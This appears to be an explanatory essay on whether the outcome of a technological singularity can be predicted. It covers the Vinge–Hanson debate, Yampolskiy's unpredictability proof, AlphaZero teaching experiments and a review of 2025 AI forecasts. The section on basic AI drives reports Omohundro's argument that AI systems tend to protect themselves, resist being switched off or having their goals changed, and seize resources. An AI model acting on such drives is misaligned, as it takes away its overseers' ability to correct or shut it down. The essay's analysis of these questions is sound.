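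An action can be unpredictable and still be understandable. A chess student may fail to predict any of a grandmaster's moves, yet understand each one when the grandmaster explains it afterwards. People can also predict things they do not understand. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from patterns in their records, without knowing how the Moon moves around the Earth.

Strong unforeseeability is the hardest of the four to defend. The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the commentators Hanson invited in 1998, argued that predicting something rarely means being certain of it. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news could give Clinton a very high probability. A useful forecaster only has to judge some futures more likely than others. Nielsen accepted that forecasts about a world dominated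 by AI might be much less reliable than ordinary ones, but he thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make a useful one.

A defender of the strong claim cannot simply treat all outcomes as equally likely, because the probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the possibilities are that humanity survives or dies out, each gets 50%. If survival is split into survival under human government and survival under machine government, extinction gets only a third. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either division, so even "50%" takes some knowledge to justify. The strong claim therefore has to be that no set of probabilities is better than any other. As Bostrom noted in his comments, this goes well beyond claiming that people know little about such a world, because it means they cannot find out.

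None of the four claims requires a sudden change. More and Kurzweil discuss a "surge", in which progress speeds up continuously but still leads to a way of life that people today would find largely or completely incomprehensible.

### What Vinge defended in 1998

Vinge's early wording suggested the strong claim. He wrote of an "opaque wall" and said that things would be "completely unknowable" once machines smarter than people arrived. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept capable people from thinking past a certain point, and that many of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers in return.

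Vinge replied that progress in a superhuman world would, at the very least, be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He thought this mild form of the claim was "still very credible". His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he conceded he had no "killer argument" for it. He also said that speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly. Speculation could only be that important if some speculations were better than others, which the strong claim denies.

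Vinge added that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a less dramatic picture of a superhuman mind more plausible, in which the self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's. A huge number of processes would sort and compare information outside the mind's awareness, much as people do not notice where their own ideas come from. The result would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge thought "fairly imaginable".

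Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. He found it hard to object much to the replacement, "qualitatively less understandable". Vinge later explained that his claim left entirely open what form the world would take after a singularity, and Hanson concluded that the word seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

Stewart Brand, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, summarised a later talk in which Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that the other side of it would be unknowable. Vinge can therefore be cited for this strong claim, but he defended a weaker one when other people challenged it.

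### The goldfish analogy

Vinge's intuition owed a lot to a comparison with animals. In September 1998 he wrote that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. The flexibility of the human mind had been enough to cope with earlier technical changes, but he expected this one to be greater in kind. As an argument, the comparison has three steps:

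1. A superhuman mind would be as far above people as people are above goldfish.
2. Goldfish cannot understand or predict people.
3. Whatever stops goldfish from understanding people would also stop people from understanding a superhuman mind.

The first step assumes strong superhumanity, since extra speed alone would not create so wide a gap. The critics mostly disputed the other two steps rather than this assumption.

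Hanson rejected the idea that minds stand on a single ladder, with each creature unable to understand those well above it. In his view, a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think in abstract terms. Humans gained this ability when they acquired a general language, which can express a wide range of claims, including claims about minds unlike their own. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, added that the sciences of mind already have concepts for describing a "zoo" of possible minds. If superhuman minds were incomprehensible, all those concepts would miss what mattered, and people would be unable to learn the right ones. He thought it more likely that people's ability to predict fades gradually into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has.

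Hanson also pointed out that a group can understand more than any of its members. In the same online discussion as Finney (1998), Damien Sullivan remarked that reportedly no one person understands a whole Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Ten thousand engineers together might likewise understand a superhuman design too large for any one engineer.

The weakness in this reply is that there could be a second threshold above the human one. A goldfish does not notice that it lacks abstract thought, and people might not notice what they lack either. Hanson could fairly say that nobody has produced evidence of such a threshold, but the evidence would be hard to recognise. Sullivan, who agreed with Hanson, admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

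Sullivan (1998), in a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, gave a more technical reason to doubt a second threshold. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation another computer can, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. A superhuman AI would be a program running on a computer, so a person could in principle follow it step by step. "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," Sullivan wrote. He compared people and such an AI to an old processor and a new one. The old processor can compute anything the new one can, but its answer may be out of date by the time it arrives.

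A person who could follow the machine's thinking in principle would be far too slow to do so in practice. If the machine performs 10^15 operations per second, the central estimate for a human brain, and a person performs one per second, that person would need about 32 million years to follow one second of the machine's thinking. All eight billion people alive, sharing the work perfectly, would need about a day and a half.

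A person could also follow every step of a computation without understanding it. A clerk could do all the arithmetic of a chess program by hand and arrive at an excellent move without knowing why it was good. Sullivan's argument makes it hard to claim that a machine's thinking is beyond anything people could ever compute, but it does not show that people could find a summary short enough to grasp, which understanding usually requires. Sullivan called the opposing view only "slightly incoherent" and did not know whether he could prove it inconsistent.

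The programmer Hal Finney questioned whether lower animals are as helpless as the analogy assumes. He argued that insects have a working model of the world, even though they understand nothing in the human sense. A butterfly's instincts lead it to flowers and away from large animals, including the people who try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years. These insects could not predict an election, but they predict people reasonably well in the terms their own models use. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds while missing most of what went on inside them.

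This answers the strong claim well because it allows for a vast gap in intelligence and still leaves room for useful prediction. It is less comforting than it sounds, though, because the butterfly's rule protects it from a child with a net but not from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, which matters to the butterfly just as much. Insects also evolved their rules over many generations in which the badly adapted ones died, while people meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would have had no chance to adapt in this way.

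Vinge's reply to Hanson relied on what he expected superhuman minds to be like. He drew on distributed systems, in which many computers share a task and programs start, merge and stop as the work requires. If some of those programs were as capable as a person, he thought, the idea of a lasting self might no longer apply, and much of human thinking about minds assumes such a self. He apologised that his points depended on these assumptions. His points give a reason to expect that people would find such a mind very strange, but people can still study and describe strange things, as Vinge did in his reply.

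### Predicting a stronger player

Another argument, about what prediction involves, grew out of a problem Vinge had as a writer. After writing a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, he tried to write one about the first human to receive the same treatment. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The author would have to think of a cleverer character's ideas before he could write them down.

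*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, illustrates the reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted its moves without a computer's help, but they could still be fairly confident that it would win.

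Suppose an observer can guess each of a strong chess program's moves correctly half the time, which would be impressive. If the guesses are independent, the chance of predicting all 40 of its moves in a game is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Now suppose the program is Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, and it is playing a club player rated 1800. By the usual rating formula, the club player should score about one point in every 8,000 games. The observer can therefore be almost certain that Komodo will win, despite having almost no chance of predicting all its moves. As a program gets stronger, the observer becomes more confident that it will win but less able to predict its moves. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

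This uncertainty differs from that of a dice roll. Imagine a second program that picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities that the observer gave for Komodo's. Before each move, the observer's forecast is the same for both programs, but the forecasts for the whole game are very different, because Komodo chooses its moves to win and the random player will soon blunder. A surprising move from the random player is probably a mistake, while one from Komodo probably means that the observer has missed something. For example, in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo astonished commentators with its 37th move and went on to win.

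An observer of a chess game knows the program's goal and the range of possible actions, while an observer of the real world might not know either. Anyone who thought that Komodo was trying to lose would get nearly every result wrong, and the better Komodo played, the worse the forecast would be. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A superhuman AI acting in the world at large might find options that nobody had thought of. So the chess example shows that a smarter mind need not be unpredictable in every respect, but applying it outside a game requires independent evidence about what the machine is trying to do.

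### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the argument about prediction into a formal impossibility claim. He says no one can predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals.

Mind Matters (2019) gives the proof, which works by contradiction:

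1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Somebody who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition was false.

The third step works only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least all those that take superior intelligence. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for people to know the best play in every position, so a careful child can play as well as a superintelligence. The child can predict that a superintelligence will block a row of two, but this does not make the child superintelligent. Most of what a very intelligent machine did in a day might be just as easy to foresee. The proof still allows a person to predict such a machine correctly nine times in ten, though not every time.

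The second and third steps also assume that the person predicts without help. Someone with a copy of the program could give the copy the same situation and watch what it did. If the program always does the same thing in the same situation, that person would know the decision in advance without becoming any smarter. Arbital's version of the chess argument avoids this problem by ruling out help from machines.

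Yampolskiy does not claim that the proof supports strong unforeseeability. According to Mind Matters, he cautions that unpredictability still allows statistical forecasts that do better than chance. The proof limits how good such forecasts can get, and he expects the limit to matter most when a superintelligence works in an unfamiliar field. The claim also concerns specific actions, so it does not limit forecasts of results, as in Komodo's case.

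Perfect prediction is a very high standard. Nobody can precisely and consistently predict what even a friend of ordinary intelligence will say next. People still live and trade with one another because they know roughly what to expect.

*Impossibility theorems in AI* lists unpredictability alongside two claims about explanation that Yampolskiy also makes. Unexplainability means that, for some decisions, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions. Like the proof, both claims use a standard of 100%. By that standard, people do not understand the weather or each other's brains, but a partial explanation is often enough to act on. For example, a patient who is told that a tablet widens the blood vessels learns why it lowers blood pressure, even though the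 explanation leaves out nearly all the chemistry.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. His argument does not mention superhuman minds.

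This argument seems to apply even more strongly to a singularity, since superhuman minds would presumably make discoveries faster than people do. But it rules out less than it seems to. Nobody can state a discovery in advance without making it, but people can often forecast its effects from a rough description of what it will do. Moravec, for example, forecast the price of computation fairly well without knowing which inventions would lower it.

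Some effects depend on discoveries that nobody has reason to expect. In 1894, a year before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, a doctor could have said how useful it would be to see a broken bone without cutting the patient open, but had no reason to expect that anyone would soon manage it. A forecaster can allow for such discoveries only by leaving some probability for outcomes that nobody has described. Popper himself did not think his argument ruled out every kind of social prediction, and he said that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

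His argument also applies to every period in which people learn new things, so it cannot show that a singularity would be unforeseeable in some special way. But it helps give mild unforeseeability a definite meaning. Sullivan observed that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and that people in 1898 could not predict 1998. If superhuman minds made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, predicting the world ten years ahead would be about as hard as predicting 1998 was in 1898.

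Sullivan thought Vinge was instead worried about a future whose possibilities nobody could even imagine. He wrote that science-fiction writers do not mind being wrong, but are in trouble when they cannot project anything at all. He did not think people had reached that point, and he noted that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving the dead so that later generations could revive them.

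### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had learned

The claim that people could not understand a superhuman mind even with its help can be partly tested in chess, where programs have been superhuman for decades. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that people did not have, and then to teach them to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games.

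They distinguished three possible reasons for a machine's superhuman ability: more calculation, new ways of reasoning about what people already know, or knowledge that people lack. They looked for the last two because extra calculation cannot be taught to people.

When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network produces a long list of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, so that a position scores higher along that direction the more the idea applies to it. They looked for ideas that motivate a whole sequence of moves, and used both the network and AlphaZero's search through possible continuations to find them. Many directions may fit the same set of positions. To choose among them, the method finds the direction v that satisfies

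minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small tends to set most of the numbers to zero, which removes information that has nothing to do with the idea.

The researchers used two tests to shorten the list. To check that an idea was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept only ideas that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games. To check that it was teachable, they tested whether another AI system that lacked the idea could learn and use it. They then turned the remaining ideas into chess puzzles.

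Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the moves AlphaZero had chosen, and then tried more puzzles based on the same ideas. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one example, most strong players would press an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side, and according to Schut and colleagues only this plan kept its advantage. They report that many of the ideas combined familiar principles in ways that chess teaching discourages. They suspect that human players, unlike AlphaZero, decide too early which principles matter in a position.

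This is direct evidence against the view that people cannot understand what a superhuman system knows. The grandmasters could also predict more of AlphaZero's choices after the lesson than before it, so how unpredictable a stronger player is depends partly on how long people have studied it.

The experiment was small, though. It compared the scores of only four players before and after, so some of the improvement might have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. The researchers also discarded ideas that another AI could not learn, and their method could find only ideas that fit a single direction in the network. If AlphaZero has ideas that nobody can teach, this procedure would probably have missed them. Chess is also unusually easy to test this way, because the rules are fixed and a strong program can check whether a move is good. If an AI with a superhuman understanding of economics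 taught a lesson, it might take years of events to show that the lesson was right.

The grandmasters also had a lifetime of chess experience, and an ordinary player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. If other fields are similar, a few specialists might follow parts of a superhuman system's reasoning, while everyone else would have to trust the specialists.

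## What can be predicted about a world with superhuman AI

Even if strong unforeseeability is false, forecasts about a world with superhuman AI need some basis. People have looked for one in the physical and mathematical limits on every machine, the economics of competition, aims that intelligent machines would probably share, and the values of the people who build them.

### Limits on every machine

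Michael Nielsen argued in 1998 that people can often identify limits on a future technology without knowing how it will work. Special relativity, for example, implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which physicists have strong reasons to think is impossible. Light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a machine on Earth that sends a question to one on Mars will wait at least six minutes for the answer, however intelligent the two machines are.

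Physicists can also find new limits in theories they already have. In 1982 two groups used only basic quantum mechanics from the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, the full physical description of something like a single particle of light. Nielsen used this example against people who say that a superhuman AI will do anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict it. Even if the AI will do all that, people can still learn a great deal about what those laws allow.

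Other limits come from mathematics. Succinct Circuit Value is the problem of working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in every case. Suppose it takes 2^n steps to solve for a description of n symbols. At 10^21 steps per second, roughly the peak speed of the largest data centre, a description of 100 symbols would take about 40 years. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more symbols in the same time.

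Limits such as relativity leave very different futures open. Machines could cure every disease or kill everyone without violating it. Nielsen himself was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Vinge warned that some barriers that look permanent may turn out to be misconceptions. Even when a problem is proven to be hard in general, a machine may still find good answers in the cases it meets.

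### Competition

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies standard economics to a world in which the first human-level machines are emulations of human brains, or "ems". Suppose an em does work worth $50 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour. Owners profit by making more copies until competition among the copies pushes the wage down to little more than $1. Hanson concluded that most ems would earn barely enough to cover their running costs. He expected the economy to double perhaps every month or so, and humans to live on investments because they could no longer compete for jobs.

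Hanson could draw on what social scientists know about people, because ems would have human motives. Today's leading AI systems are not brain emulations, so that part of the forecast may not apply to them. The argument about wages is more robust, since an owner can copy a trained neural network as easily as an em. But that argument fails if one company or government gets far enough ahead to suppress its rivals, because the leader could then limit the number of copies and keep their price high. Bostrom thought economics would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but suspected there might be only one.

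In 1998, Yudkowsky raised a more radical objection, arguing that limited resources, conflicting goals and even separate agents are features of the present world that might not survive a singularity. The physical limits are evidence against his claim about resources, since any machine needs energy and can reach only a finite amount of it. He may have been right about conflicting goals and separate agents.

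### Goals that serve almost any purpose

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve their abilities and acquire resources. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and one built to make money for a bank would both do better with more computers, and neither would reach its goal if somebody switched it off or gave it a different one. Bostrom later called this tendency instrumental convergence. If it holds, a forecaster can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its ultimate goal.

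Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half that speed it would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, a tiny part of the galaxy's age. Astronomers have seen no sign of such an expansion elsewhere. That may count against the prediction, or it may only mean that nobody else nearby has built a superintelligence.

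Omohundro's argument shows that resources are useful, but not how far a machine would go to get them. A machine whose only goal is to finish one translation by noon would gain little from taking over a second data centre. Nielsen doubted that very intelligent beings must want to dominate everything, and remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He pointed out that humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. Vinge replied that superhuman minds might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, but that second- and third-rate ones might stay behind.

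### The values of the builders

Bostrom also suggested looking at the people who will create the first superintelligence. He reasoned that they could influence its values, and that it would have the technology to make the world fit those values. A forecaster who knew what the creators wanted could therefore predict roughly where the world would end up. According to this idea, which Bostrom called the track hypothesis, each value that influential people might plausibly hold has a track leading to an end state that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours, and events that start along a track continue to its end.

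If the creators valued only pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach to produce the most pleasure. Bostrom admitted that a forecaster who knew this might still be unable to work out the best arrangement or imagine living in it. In that sense, he thought, such beings could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The forecaster could still predict many aspects of their behaviour.

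The hypothesis assumes that the creators make no serious mistake. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody had intended, in which case its creators' wishes would be a poor guide to its behaviour. This is a bigger problem for AI systems that learn from training, because developers reward certain behaviour instead of writing the values in directly, and then have to judge from the results what the system has learned to pursue. Explicit instructions can also go wrong. As Yudkowsky noted in 1998, telling a machine to serve humans doesn't work if it can take "humans" to mean robots.

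The creators may also disagree with each other, and most people value many things, so there may be no single quantity for the machine to maximise. Still, guessing who will be in charge and what they will want is a familiar kind of problem, and people sometimes get it right.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Nobody can check predictions about a world with superhuman AI yet. The closest evidence is how well people have forecast earlier AI systems. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an online survey about the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

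| Question | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | almost none |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
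| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | about half the true figure |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | about three times too high |

The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But respondents who expected this later were about as accurate in their survey predictions for 2025.

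Some well-known individuals did much worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, one of a few famous mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar reward. None did, although one miss is only weak evidence against a 60% forecast.

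*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, is a more ambitious forecast. In it, AI fully automates programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. He also said that a vague story is more likely to be true. If a story has ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, there is only an 11% chance that all ten are.

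*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, compares the speed of real progress with the scenario's. If something the scenario expected within a year takes two years, the pace is 50%. The paper puts the overall pace of the numerical predictions at about 65% and reports that most of the others were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take place between months 32 and 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

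That average combines predictions that varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI has since found that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty tests, which may explain part of the shortfall. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the real lead was two months at most.

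In a later update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The project also chose the measures and did the grading itself. More importantly, the parts of the scenario it has graded so far describe AI systems well short of superintelligence.

Even the present can be hard to measure. One of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts full automation of coding from u, the factor by which AI already speeds up programmers. He assumes that u − 1 doubles every five months and that automation arrives when u reaches 20:

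months to wait = 5 × log2(19/(u − 1))

His own estimate of u is 2, which gives a wait of 21 months. A survey of Anthropic's staff put it at 4, which gives 13 months. His rough lower bound of 1.04 gives 44 months. The forecasts differ by more than two and a half years because people disagree about how useful AI is today.

Forecasts of more distant milestones have also changed considerably. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around 2040 at the end of 2022 to October 2032 by July 2026. At least one of these forecasts must be wrong by several years, but nobody can tell which until such a system exists.

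### Abilities and social effects

In the 2025 survey, people predicted test scores better than they predicted revenue or public opinion. The biggest error in *AI 2027* was also about public attention to AI. The scenario has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but its authors have seen no sign of that.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts show a similar difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises his account of the next five years as largely right, though the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen. Second Thoughts quotes a co-author of *AI 2027* acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

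There are exceptions. *AI 2027* came close on revenue, while the survey's respondents were off by 20 points on computer security and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had worse data to extrapolate from. If so, better records of jobs and sales might make those forecasts somewhat more accurate.

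The effects of a new ability also depend on many other people's decisions, so data can't be the whole explanation. Faster coding, for example, leads to useful software only if someone decides what to build, tests it and persuades people to use it. A forecaster who predicted the growth in coding perfectly but assumed that useful software would grow equally fast could be badly wrong.

Nobody could have predicted from the models' test scores how AI would do in online shopping either, because that also depended on where customers were willing to shop. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), web browsers with built-in AI agents struggled to attract users, and a checkout feature that OpenAI tested with Walmart gave disappointing results. Walmart then did well with a chatbot in its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried.

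Effects on jobs may take longer to judge. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern to rise sharply because of AI's impact on the job market, but Epoch AI found no such surge. Observer expects the effects of AI already in use to take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets, even if no new models appear. If so, a correct forecast of job losses could look wrong for years.

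People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about the consequences. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) what would follow from several hypothetical developments. METR reports that some people expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

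Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, is even harder to grade. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that forecasts can be checked against benchmark scores and revenue, but that there is no comparable measure of whether a model is aligned. This matters for the track hypothesis, which depends on whether models are aligned.

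### Whether forecasts can guide choices

Bostrom argued in 1998 that strong unforeseeability would leave people with no reason to steer a singularity towards a good outcome. For example, a government that cares about the world after a singularity could defend making companies test their AI systems for dangerous behaviour only by claiming that the tests make a good outcome more likely. Under strong unforeseeability, nobody can know that. Anyone who wants to abolish the tests so that the benefits arrive sooner has the same problem.

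Anyone who accepts strong unforeseeability has to stop recommending policies for the sake of what happens after a singularity. This conclusion is unwelcome, but that doesn't make the claim false. Some reasons to act would remain. For example, a person who likes life as it is might want to delay a singularity by ten years to have ten more years of it.

Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, joked that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, and if strong unforeseeability is true, no one has a better way to predict it.

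Hanson complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block, drawing on a comparison by Anders Sandberg. Sandberg had noticed that many discussions ended with somebody saying that nobody can predict anything about the world after a singularity, much as religious believers end theirs with "It is the Will of God". He also thought that seeing the singularity as destiny made people feel helpless.

Vinge replied that speculation would be vital if the change came slowly. People would then have time to compare their forecasts with events and correct their plans. But thinking ahead could matter even more before a fast change, which would leave no time for corrections. For example, Vinge feared a very fast transition during an arms race, with two governments spying on each other and taking enormous risks in the final hours. If that is plausible, governments have a reason to avoid such a race long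 before either side is close to winning it.

People can also plan without settling on one forecast. Porter suggested listing the questions on which scenarios differ and considering every combination of answers. Planners might ask whether the change is fast, whether several superintelligences compete, and whether they have the values their creators intended. These three yes-or-no questions give eight scenarios, and planners can then look for measures that help in most of them. For example, a hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is better off in nearly any scenario where it survives.

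The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to dates in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks there is a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, so he calls any plan that needs more time a bad one. He says the same of a plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

### Certain to come, impossible to foresee

People could be certain that a singularity will happen without being able to know its results, just as someone can be sure that a letter will arrive tomorrow without knowing its contents.

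A singularity by definition changes human affairs radically, so anyone who is certain that one is coming is already certain of something about the world afterwards. Strong unforeseeability therefore needs at least one exception. Its defenders then have to explain why they can know that human affairs will change radically but not, for instance, that signals will still travel no faster than light.

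The arguments that a singularity is certain also rely on predictions about superhuman machines. Good's intelligence explosion requires each machine to design a better one. If nobody can know what a superhuman machine will do, nobody can be sure that it will build a successor. It might refuse, for example, because a more intelligent machine with different goals would threaten its own goals. Someone who accepts strong unforeseeability can therefore be confident, at most, that people will build the first machine more intelligent than themselves, not that machines thousands of times more intelligent will follow.

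These difficulties mostly disappear if one claims only that a singularity is likely and that its results would be harder to foresee than those of earlier changes. By September 1998, Vinge was defending a position close to this.

The problems of prediction become worse when someone also claims that the result will be good. In his 1998 comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not model the singularity, yet he was confident that its moral value would far outweigh humanity's. He also thought it was unavoidable unless humanity died out first. Vinge replied that he felt a strong emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's essay, and that this ought to make him careful. He said many of the most successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true. He added that such claims are sometimes true, and that people would have to compare their scenarios with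 events as they happened. Yudkowsky later gave up his optimism and became known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone.
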